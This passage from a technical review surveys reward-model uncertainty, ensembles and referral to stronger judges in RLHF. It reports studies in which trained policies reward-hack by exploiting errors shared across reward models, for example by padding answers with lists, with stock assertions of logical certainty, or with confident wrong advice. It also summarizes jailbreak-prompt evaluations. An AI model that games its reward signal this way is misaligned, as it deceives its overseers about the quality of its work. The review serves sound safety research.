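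The researchers also used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and the other models to score its picks. By the first model's own scores, the average reward was 2.21 points higher than for a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. The gap between 2.21 and 1.68 is mostly individual error. The remaining 1.68 points combine real improvement with any errors that all 25 models share, and the scores don't show how much comes from each.

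During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the researchers sampled five completions per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the two models had different pretraining.

Ensembles did improve best-of-64 selection on the Reddit task. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting policy in 90 percent of cases when the choice used the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining. The figure was 87.3 percent using the mean of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 85.3 percent using a single reward model. With different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5 percent and taking the lowest score gave 88.3 percent, so neither of these more cautious rules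 beat the mean. Such rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the ensembles. The table shows the larger model's reward for assistant answers after training against the smallest reward models, with each ensemble using the mean of its members' scores.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
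|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Separate pretraining prevented most of the damage from the weaker penalty, but the reward still fell. These figures may be too favorable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones and probably makes some of the same errors. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, as the judge, they found more overoptimization.

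They then looked at what the policies were writing, and found changes that no ensemble prevented:

- In the assistant task, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8 percent in the comparison data to about 50 percent. Preferred and rejected answers had contained lists equally often.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they had in common with the post doubled too. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
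- News summaries became shorter and lost most of their numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to where ensembles disagree. Members give useful uncertainty estimates for completions near the boundary between good and bad in the training data. Far from the data, they can all extrapolate in the same way, and optimization moves the policy into that region. In the earlier example, this would happen if all five members gave headings the same positive weight. The researchers suggest that Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way. They also note that uncertainty formulas based on the finite number of comparisons do not account for errors in the pretrained features, which is the weakness of a Laplace posterior on a linear head.

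The list result matters for safety because it rules out the simplest explanation, that annotators preferred lists. All members can share a bias that isn't visible in the comparisons, so checking the labels for a harmful pattern is not enough.

### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

In the same year, Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles with a small KL penalty eliminated overoptimization. Their labels came from the same gold reward model that judged the final policy, so a bias in that model could never appear as an error. They also flipped some labels at random, but random flips do not favor any particular kind of completion. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human annotators, who may consistently favor long or confident completions.

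The length of training also differed. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence over the course of a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new policy roughly to convergence for each KL weight. This gave each policy more time to find errors that all ensemble members shared.

The second study's ensemble members were pretrained separately, while those of Coste and colleagues varied only in the seed. Separate pretraining should have made the ensembles more robust, but the policies still exploited them. Both results can be right, because ensembles remove much of the error from seeds and random label noise but not the errors from shared data and similar networks. Developers who train on human preferences are closer to the second study's setup, though its reward models were small by current standards.

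### Evaluators from different model families

Ensemble members could differ much more than these did if developers used networks from different companies, with different pretraining data and architectures. Rentschler and Roberts tested this during training in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math without giving it the answers. Its reward was the log probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent.

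After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with stock phrases asserting that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and some repeated the final answer over and over. The researchers then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The policy had learned to produce empty arguments that most of the evaluators scored highly.

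Averaging log probabilities is already a fairly pessimistic rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the result is equivalent to a probability of 31 percent, compared with 75 percent for an ordinary average. A very low probability from one evaluator would therefore have greatly reduced the policy's reward.

Information from outside the panel helped. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answers to 10 percent of the problems into the evaluator's prompt, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 percent it declined only slightly. This agrees with the proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. An equivalent for harm might be expert labels on a small share of prompts, but experts would have to judge new completions throughout training, whereas the answer to a math problem never changes. The evaluators were also general language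 models answering a question, not reward models trained on comparisons.

Language models often make the same mistakes on fixed questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

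More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the first dataset, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models had the same developer, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Better reward models could therefore have less error overall but share a larger part of that error, which would make their disagreement a worse guide to the errors that remain.

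*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts shared error into an effective number of independent judges, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five ensemble members with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench and found a correlation of 0.44, which made them equivalent to about two independent judges. Their majority vote chose the better completion 92.7 percent of the time, while the best single judge did so 95.5 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached 99.5 percent by majority vote.

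Agreement among all nine judges was weak evidence that they were right. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 9.1 percent of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. The correct label was the majority view of 100 annotators, so some of these cases are debatable. But even on items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

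Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average error correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly reports that a large Qwen judge's errors were closer to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen judge's. Replacing one judge with another improved accuracy most (by 10 points, compared with 3) where their errors had overlapped least, though the study had only six such setups.

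The correlation of 0.8 in the worked example is higher than Kohli's figures but has some precedent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. That figure overstates their shared mistakes, because surprising outcomes affect all forecasters alike. If three forecasters correctly give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads and it lands heads, all three have an error of −0.5, although none made a mistake. Reward models that start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons could still share more error than judges from different companies do.

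### Harms that annotators also liked

All ensemble members are likely to overrate a harmful completion if annotators tended to like completions of its kind, because every member learns that preference from the same choices. More comparisons from the same annotators would reduce the members' individual errors but not this shared one, so disagreement among members would fall while they still overrated the completion.

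All members of an ensemble may overrate confident wrong advice. A friendly paragraph saying that two drugs are safe together may look better to a layperson than one that says the evidence is unclear. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes evidence that annotators are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human choices behind such models showed a dislike of hedging but no preference for phrases of certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with higher stated confidence, whether or not people had preferred that answer.

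The bias has persisted in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a standard benchmark. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Three of the five had the same training pipeline, so they are not five independent cases, but the other two were trained differently and one had a much older architecture.

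Length bias, by contrast, varied across the models in the same study. The older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the original bias. An ensemble of these models would tend to disagree about a long answer, so a penalty based on disagreement could apply. On a confident wrong answer, however, the members are biased in the same direction. Fein and colleagues reduced this confidence bias in all five models by removing the direction in the models' internal features that separates hedged from direct answers. This correction does not require the models to disagree, but developers have to know which bias they are looking for.

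It is less certain that ensemble members share errors that favor flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gave reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, with 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, agreement had the higher average score. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The rate was similar across different reward models, but they may not fail on the same questions. If five models each favored agreement on an independent 35 percent of questions, all five would do so on only about 0.5 percent, and an ensemble would help greatly. If they all failed on the same questions, the figure would be 35 percent, and an ensemble would not help at all.

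*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models trained on the same data with human judgments of rewritten answers. The models favored flattering rewrites about as often as people did, so that bias was already present in human preferences. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. When just one answer in a training comparison contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time, so a slight preference in the labels may be enough to produce a strong bias in the models.

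But not all annotators reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of crowdworker judgments, by 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and by 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

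Five reward models trained on Chatbot Arena votes with different seeds would probably all overrate a reply that excuses a user's cruelty to a relative. If some members were trained on Community Alignment instead, the members' scores for that reply might differ, and a penalty for disagreement could lower its reward. For harms of this kind, varying the annotators may help more than varying the seeds. Varying the annotators would not help with confident wrong advice if every group of annotators misses the same factual errors.

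## Whether uncertainty is higher on poor completions

High uncertainty could mean that a completion's score is probably wrong, that the completion is probably poor, or that it is probably harmful. Researchers often go from one of these claims to the next without testing whether it follows. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, bases a training method on the assumption that a reward's error stays below some function of its uncertainty.

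A completion can be wrongly scored, poor, or harmful without being the other two. A careful answer about a rare drug interaction may be good but get a score that is far too low. A page of gibberish is poor but harmless. Clear instructions for poisoning someone are harmful even though they answer the question well.

Even a perfect estimate of the size of the error need not correlate with quality. Suppose quality averages 0 with a variance of 1, and a completion's score is its quality plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation u. The expected quality of a completion with score r is then

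r / (1 + u²)

A completion with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1.6 if its uncertainty u is 0.5, and 0.4 if u is 2. For a score of −2, the expected qualities are −1.6 and −0.4. Higher uncertainty therefore means lower expected quality for a high-scoring completion and higher expected quality for a low-scoring one. These effects cancel across all completions, so the correlation between uncertainty and quality is zero. Because best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor high scores, the relevant correlation for a penalty is the one among high-scoring completions.

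### Does disagreement predict errors?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested the claim about errors directly. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member started with its own random output layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons, each counted twice.

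The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When the average gave a summary a 70 percent chance of winning, people chose it roughly 70 percent of the time. To test whether the ensemble's members also disagreed more where its predictions were wrong, the researchers needed to know the true probabilities, so they trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of this relabelled data. For each test comparison, they compared the variance of the members' predicted probabilities with the divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability.

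The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 for the weakest ensembles, which had three members, and 0.36 for the best one, which had 42. If uncertainty and error follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a rank correlation of 0.36, flagging the most uncertain fifth of comparisons would catch about 37 percent of the fifth with the largest errors, compared with 20 percent by chance. Arbitrary constant offsets between members can't explain the weak correlation, because they cancel in a predicted preference.

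A reward model ensemble can be well calibrated and still give a weak signal of its errors because most of the uncertainty in this dataset is aleatoric. People often disagree about summaries, and the ensemble can learn how often they do even if its members don't disagree with each other on the cases they haven't learned to judge.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models or using thousands of members.

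Later work supports part of this explanation. Zhai and colleagues suspected the same of LoRA ensembles in 2024, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that separate pretraining increases disagreement on optimized text. However, models that disagree more don't necessarily disagree most where they are wrong. The ten reward models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) disagreed even about the differences between accepted and rejected completions, but that doesn't show that they disagreed most on the pairs they ranked wrongly.

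*Wrong Together* (2026) reports a much stronger signal in a related task, where several language models simulate how users would answer questions. For contrasts, meaning differences between two estimates, the models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one in 87 percent of random pairings. For absolute levels, the figure was 16 points lower. An ensemble with one model from each pretraining family reached 88 percent for contrasts, but the spread of repeated samples from the same models did too, so varied pretraining may not have been the reason. Disagreement worked well even though 58 percent of the error variance was common to all the simulators.

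### Choosing comparisons to label

If a reward model is more uncertain when it is wrong, labelling the comparisons it is uncertain about should improve it faster than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving tested this approach, called active learning, on a reward model with 417 million parameters, acquiring 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and labelled the one that seemed most informative. They tried three rules for choosing it: the prediction closest to 50 percent, the largest variance between ensemble members, and the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member. None of these rules was significantly better than labelling at random.

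Other researchers had more success in 2024. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reports high performance with far fewer labels when uncertainty guides the choice of completions. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* also reports needing far fewer labels, but its method selects varied prompts as well as uncertain ones, which was crucial for avoiding redundant labels.

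The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a policy trained with fewer than 20,000 labels matched one that ordinary training had produced with 200,000. The researchers sampled 16 completions for each prompt from a 9-billion-parameter policy. An ensemble of 100 heads predicted the preference for each of the 120 possible pairs, and the researchers requested a label for the pair whose predictions had the highest variance. Each head added a trained network to a fixed random one, so the heads could remain different where data were scarce.

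Part of that gain came from updating the reward model and the policy continuously, which helped even without uncertainty. The labels also came from a larger reward model, not people. Each choice was sampled with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the labels were noisy but fitted the formula's assumptions, which human choices often violate. Still, the method had an advantage over Gleave and Irving, who could only choose from existing comparisons and warned that newly written pairs might be more informative.

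Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing which two completions an AI judge should compare. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as insignificant.

| Pair chosen | Reward model benchmark | Average of four policy benchmarks |
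|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Training on the most uncertain pairs did not significantly improve reward models, and it produced worse policies than training on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a large gap in quality gives a clearer training signal. A pair can be uncertain just because both completions are unusual, and a policy may not learn much about what to write from comparing them.

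*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from active selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, even though each cycle took about 20 times as long. The study selected prompts by the entropy of the policy's output and pairs by the gap in reward, so it isn't a direct test of ensemble disagreement. Active selection did help in one unstable setting, where a 2-billion-parameter model was trained for harmlessness. The model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points when it trained on randomly chosen pairs, with large differences between runs, but stayed about the same with active selection.

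### Does disagreement predict low quality?

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether reward models disagree more on poor completions. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On ordinary completions from the starting policy, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05.

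They then trained another policy to write completions that one of the two reward models scored high and the other scored low. On these completions, the correlation was −0.70. They concluded that uncertainty is a useful sign of quality when it is high but provides little information in the ordinary range, and that a penalty on uncertainty may therefore add noise to training.

The first correlation is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks. Even a perfect estimate of error would not correlate with quality across ordinary completions, as the formula above shows. A fairer test would compare completions with similarly high scores, but the paper doesn't report one.

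The correlation of −0.70 also needs care, because Bukharin and colleagues changed their measure of uncertainty. They began with the standard deviation of the two scores, which for two models is proportional to the gap between them. They then redefined it as

U(x, y) = r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1 on a common scale, so with λ = 10 a one-point change in r₂ affects U ten times as much as a one-point change in r₁. U is then mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed. A correlation of −0.70 between U and the gold reward may mean little more than that the second model recognizes bad text. Even the plain gap would have this problem here, because the first model's score was high by design and most of the variation came from the second.

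The new definition also makes the result for ordinary completions hard to interpret. If the two reward models correlate equally well with the gold reward and λ is 10, U's correlation with the gold reward is 90 to 100 percent as strong as theirs, with the opposite sign. A correlation of −0.05 would then imply that both models barely correlated with the gold reward on ordinary completions, which is unlikely for models trained on the gold model's labels. Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both definitions, so the two correlations may not describe the same quantity.

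The range of uncertainty also affects the correlation, which usually gets stronger when the data cover a wider range, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Suppose uncertainty and quality have a correlation of −0.70 on the provoked completions, and the same slope and scatter apply to ordinary ones. If uncertainty varies only a fifth as much among ordinary completions, the correlation there is −0.19, and if it varies a twentieth as much, −0.05. Some of the contrast would therefore appear even if the same difference in disagreement predicted the same difference in quality in both sets.

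The experiment provides evidence that when one reward model's score is high and the other's is very low, the low score is usually closer to the truth. This supports worst-case optimization in extreme cases. The gold reward measured general quality, so the result is not evidence about harm. When the researchers repeated the procedure on widely used reward models, the resulting completions included text without punctuation and long answers with nonsense in the middle.

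If uncertainty is informative only when it is very high, penalizing every completion for it is a poor use of the signal. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the penalty is unrelated to both score and quality. Subtracting the penalty then weakens the correlation between reward and quality by about 11 percent. Developers can avoid this by acting only on the most uncertain completions, either retraining the reward model on them or sending them to a better judge. A false alarm then wastes some compute but doesn't distort the reward of every sample.

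### Retraining on extreme disagreements

Bukharin and colleagues used the provoked completions to repair the reward model. They paired each one with an ordinary completion that scored above average, labelled the ordinary completion as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch. After a second round of this process, they could no longer reliably provoke the same kind of failure.

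With the retrained reward model, reinforcement learning ran for up to three times as many steps before the policy began reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward model. In the simulated setup, the resulting policies did at least as well as those trained on an ensemble's mean score or on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The highest gold reward rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality didn't fall as training continued, which helps developers who can't use a gold reward to decide when to stop.

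The full procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the provoked completions were too similar to one another. On RewardBench, overall accuracy rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, but accuracy on the safety category fell from 85.4 to 85.1 percent, so the repair didn't make the reward model better at recognizing unsafe answers.

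No human labelled the added pairs, which is reasonable only if the provoked completion is worse. In tests against three widely used reward models, human annotators confirmed that it was worse in 100, 83 and 79 percent of about 50 pairs per model, so around a fifth of the automatic labels could be doubtful for some models.

The method can find only errors that the two reward models don't share, so a harmful answer that both overrate never enters the new training data. Most failures found in one of the widely used models didn't occur in the others, which suggests that the errors were largely specific to each model.

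### Referring uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Instead of retraining, a developer can let a reward model handle the cases it is confident about and send the uncertain ones to a slower, more accurate judge. Higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimate works, because sending random cases to a better judge also raises accuracy. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every signal with random referral at the same cost, and with an oracle that always decides correctly whether to refer. If the reward model costs one unit per case and the judge costs ρ units, referring a share r of the cases costs an average of 1 + ρr units per case. With ρ = 20, referring a tenth of the cases costs 3 units per case, compared with 21 for referring all of them.

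*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares referring uncertain cases to a stronger judge with referring cases at random. Its reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter language model, reads two completions together and predicts the difference in reward. They chose pairs because a difference has no arbitrary constant, so its uncertainty is well defined. The uncertainty formula resembles the Laplace posterior for a linear head and gives higher values to pairs whose features are far from those of the 6,766 training pairs. It is meant to exclude aleatoric uncertainty, because a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people disagree.

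The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons before it answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that tests whether style misleads a reward model.

| Share referred | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
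| 9 to 11% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24 to 27% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 43 to 44% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, referring the most uncertain 9 percent of pairs achieved 38 percent of the gain from referring all of them. Overall, uncertainty predicted errors only modestly. With thousands of pairs in each benchmark, the p-values Xu and colleagues report for the link between uncertainty and accuracy, below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, correspond to rank correlations of only about −0.2. A signal this weak across the whole range can still be useful when developers act only on its highest values.

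Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. With 42.5 percent of RewardBench pairs referred, the run took 609 seconds when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 541 when they were chosen at random, compared with 107 for the reward model alone and 1,113 for the judge alone. Choosing by uncertainty still saved time, because referring the most uncertain 9 percent took 245 seconds and gave about the same accuracy as referring 42.5 percent at random. The saving was much smaller on RM-Bench.

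The results for safety were mixed. In RewardBench's safety category, the largest uncertainty-based referral raised accuracy from 89.4 to 90.0 percent, while random referral raised it to 91.6. In RM-Bench's safety category, uncertainty-based referral did better, reaching 92.7 percent while random referral reached 91.6. DeepSeek-R1 alone was less than two points better than the reward model in either category, so there was little room for any referral signal to improve accuracy. The reward model may make some of the remaining mistakes with low uncertainty. *RewardUQ* counts such mistakes in its confident-false rate, and uncertainty-based referral never sends them to the judge.

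Xu and colleagues then used the combined system in reinforcement learning, with four completions for each of about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 28.1 percent of comparisons without referral, 29.8 percent when they referred the most uncertain 18 percent of pairs, and 28.5 percent when they referred a similar number at random. These differences may be partly noise, because referring about 6 percent of pairs at random gave only 26.5 percent, and labels from a better judge should not make the policy worse.

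More recent results suggest that referral saves the most when the first model is good. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) uses fast decision models as the first stage and Claude Opus as the judge. With a weak first model, referral by confidence beat random referral by 1.5 to 5 points. But on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, the system had to refer 80 percent of cases to come within a point of Opus. With a stronger first model, it matched Opus's score of 91.7 percent while referring 17 percent of cases, at 21 percent of the cost. On the harder JudgeBench, the system with the same first model referred 41 percent of cases and scored about three points below Opus.

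## Tests on harmful completions

Researchers need a separate test to show whether uncertainty identifies harm, and not just poor writing like the writing Bukharin and colleagues elicited. Most published work covers only part of that test.

### What a direct test needs

The test needs completions labelled as harmful or harmless without using the reward model or its training labels. If annotators overlooked some kind of harm in the training data and the same judgments supplied the test labels, completions with that harm would count as harmless, and correctly flagging them would count as a false alarm.

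Each prompt should also have both harmful and harmless completions. Jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, are often long and strange, and a reward model may be uncertain about any answer to them. If most of the harmful completions in a dataset answer jailbreak prompts, the reward model's uncertainty could separate harmful from harmless completions only because it is higher on strange prompts, and it could be no help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

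The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Each threshold flags the completions whose uncertainty exceeds it. The curve plots the share of harmful completions flagged (the catch rate) against the share of harmless ones flagged (the false-alarm rate) as the threshold is lowered. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful completion has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half.

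Suppose three harmful completions have uncertainties of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four harmless ones have 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The harmful completion has the higher uncertainty in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that uncertainty carries no information about harm. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, explains 0.5 the same way for confidence and correctness. Below 0.5, harmful completions tend to have more certain scores than harmless ones.

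The AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it can fairly compare an ensemble's standard deviation with a Laplace variance even though their scales differ. But it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that flag half of all harmless completions, which few developers would use. The share of harmful completions flagged at a low false-alarm rate is often more relevant.

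Finally, the test needs to compare uncertainty with the reward itself, because a low reward already suggests harm. If the reward alone separates harmful from harmless completions with an AUROC of 0.85, an uncertainty estimate with an AUROC of 0.70 may add nothing. The estimate is useful if combining it with the reward raises the AUROC above 0.85, or if it separates harmful from harmless completions among those with high rewards.

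A limited search of preprints found no study that tests ensemble variance against independent harm labels. Banerjee and colleagues and *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* report disagreement for single completions, but only for preferred answers. Standard benchmarks don't help much either, because they count how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly and ignore how confidently it ranks them, as Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Auditor*. A reward model whose confidence fell from 95 to 55 percent when a user's message contained typos would keep the same accuracy.

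### Conflicting labels and jailbreaks

The closest thing to a direct test uses a different kind of uncertainty. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, its term for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its main example is HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful of two replies and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the choices together receives the replies but not the criterion each annotator used.

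At first, the reward models could predict the labeling objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63 percent of the time.

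They then trained reward models, based on Llama 2 7B, that predict a distribution of scores for each completion. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and gives the probability that people prefer y to y′ as

P(y ≻ y′) = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(σ² + σ′²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

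The network learns σ from the comparisons, without labels for it. A detailed answer to a dangerous request wins most comparisons on helpfulness and loses most on harmlessness, so it wins about half overall, whether its opponent is strong or weak. If σ were small, the answer would usually beat weak opponents and lose to strong ones, so a large σ fits the comparisons better.

The researchers tested the reward models on 187 jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful reply from ChatGPT or Claude. The harm labels came from an earlier study by other researchers, so they did not depend on the reward models. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of prompts on which the reward model scores the harmful reply higher. The table also gives the percentage of ordinary helpfulness comparisons that each model ranks correctly.

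| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The low quantile is the score that a completion should fall below only 1 percent of the time. For a Gaussian, it equals μ − 2.33σ, which has the same form as the mean-minus-standard-deviation penalty for ensembles. In one example, a user asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply has a higher mean than the refusal, but its σ is so much larger that its low quantile is lower.

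The categorical model's result is fairly strong. The standard model trained on both kinds of labels preferred 47 of the 187 harmful replies, while the categorical model with the low quantile preferred 25. If the two results were independent, the difference would be about three standard errors. The mean-and-variance model with the low quantile preferred 38, only about one standard error below 47. Without the low quantile, both new models did worse than the standard one, so part of the quantile's benefit was making up for that difference.

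Training on harmlessness labels alone greatly reduced errors on jailbreaks, but the resulting model recognized helpful replies no better than chance. Using the low quantile avoided most of this trade-off without access to the annotators' objectives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their spread reflects conflicting labels, not limited data. The experiment therefore supports aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty as a signal of harm. Five ordinary reward models trained on the same labels would probably agree on a middling score for the stop-sign article, as with the replies that divided the psychiatrists.

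The researchers checked that their models had detected the conflict by calculating how much of the variation in scores the text explains:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²])

With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for both together. The relabelling probably made helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more than they do in most preference data. With the original labels, a reward model could learn to judge dangerous prompts by harmlessness and ordinary ones by helpfulness, which would leave less spread to detect.

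The spread also measures how divided the annotators are, not how bad the harm is. Suppose 80 percent of annotators slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and 20 percent consider A disastrous. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this comparison alone scores A higher by log 4, or about 1.4 points, and the gap would be the same if the 20 percent only mildly disliked A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, no matter how many comparisons it uses. A developer who wants severe harms to count for more needs labels that record severity.

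### A Bayesian posterior on the same test

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to the same jailbreak test. They took the standard Llama 2 reward model from the 2023 study, drew samples from a posterior over the last layer's weights and kept the rest of its network fixed. They sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of possible weights roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Unlike the Laplace approximation, this method doesn't assume that the posterior is Gaussian. They ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth sample after that.

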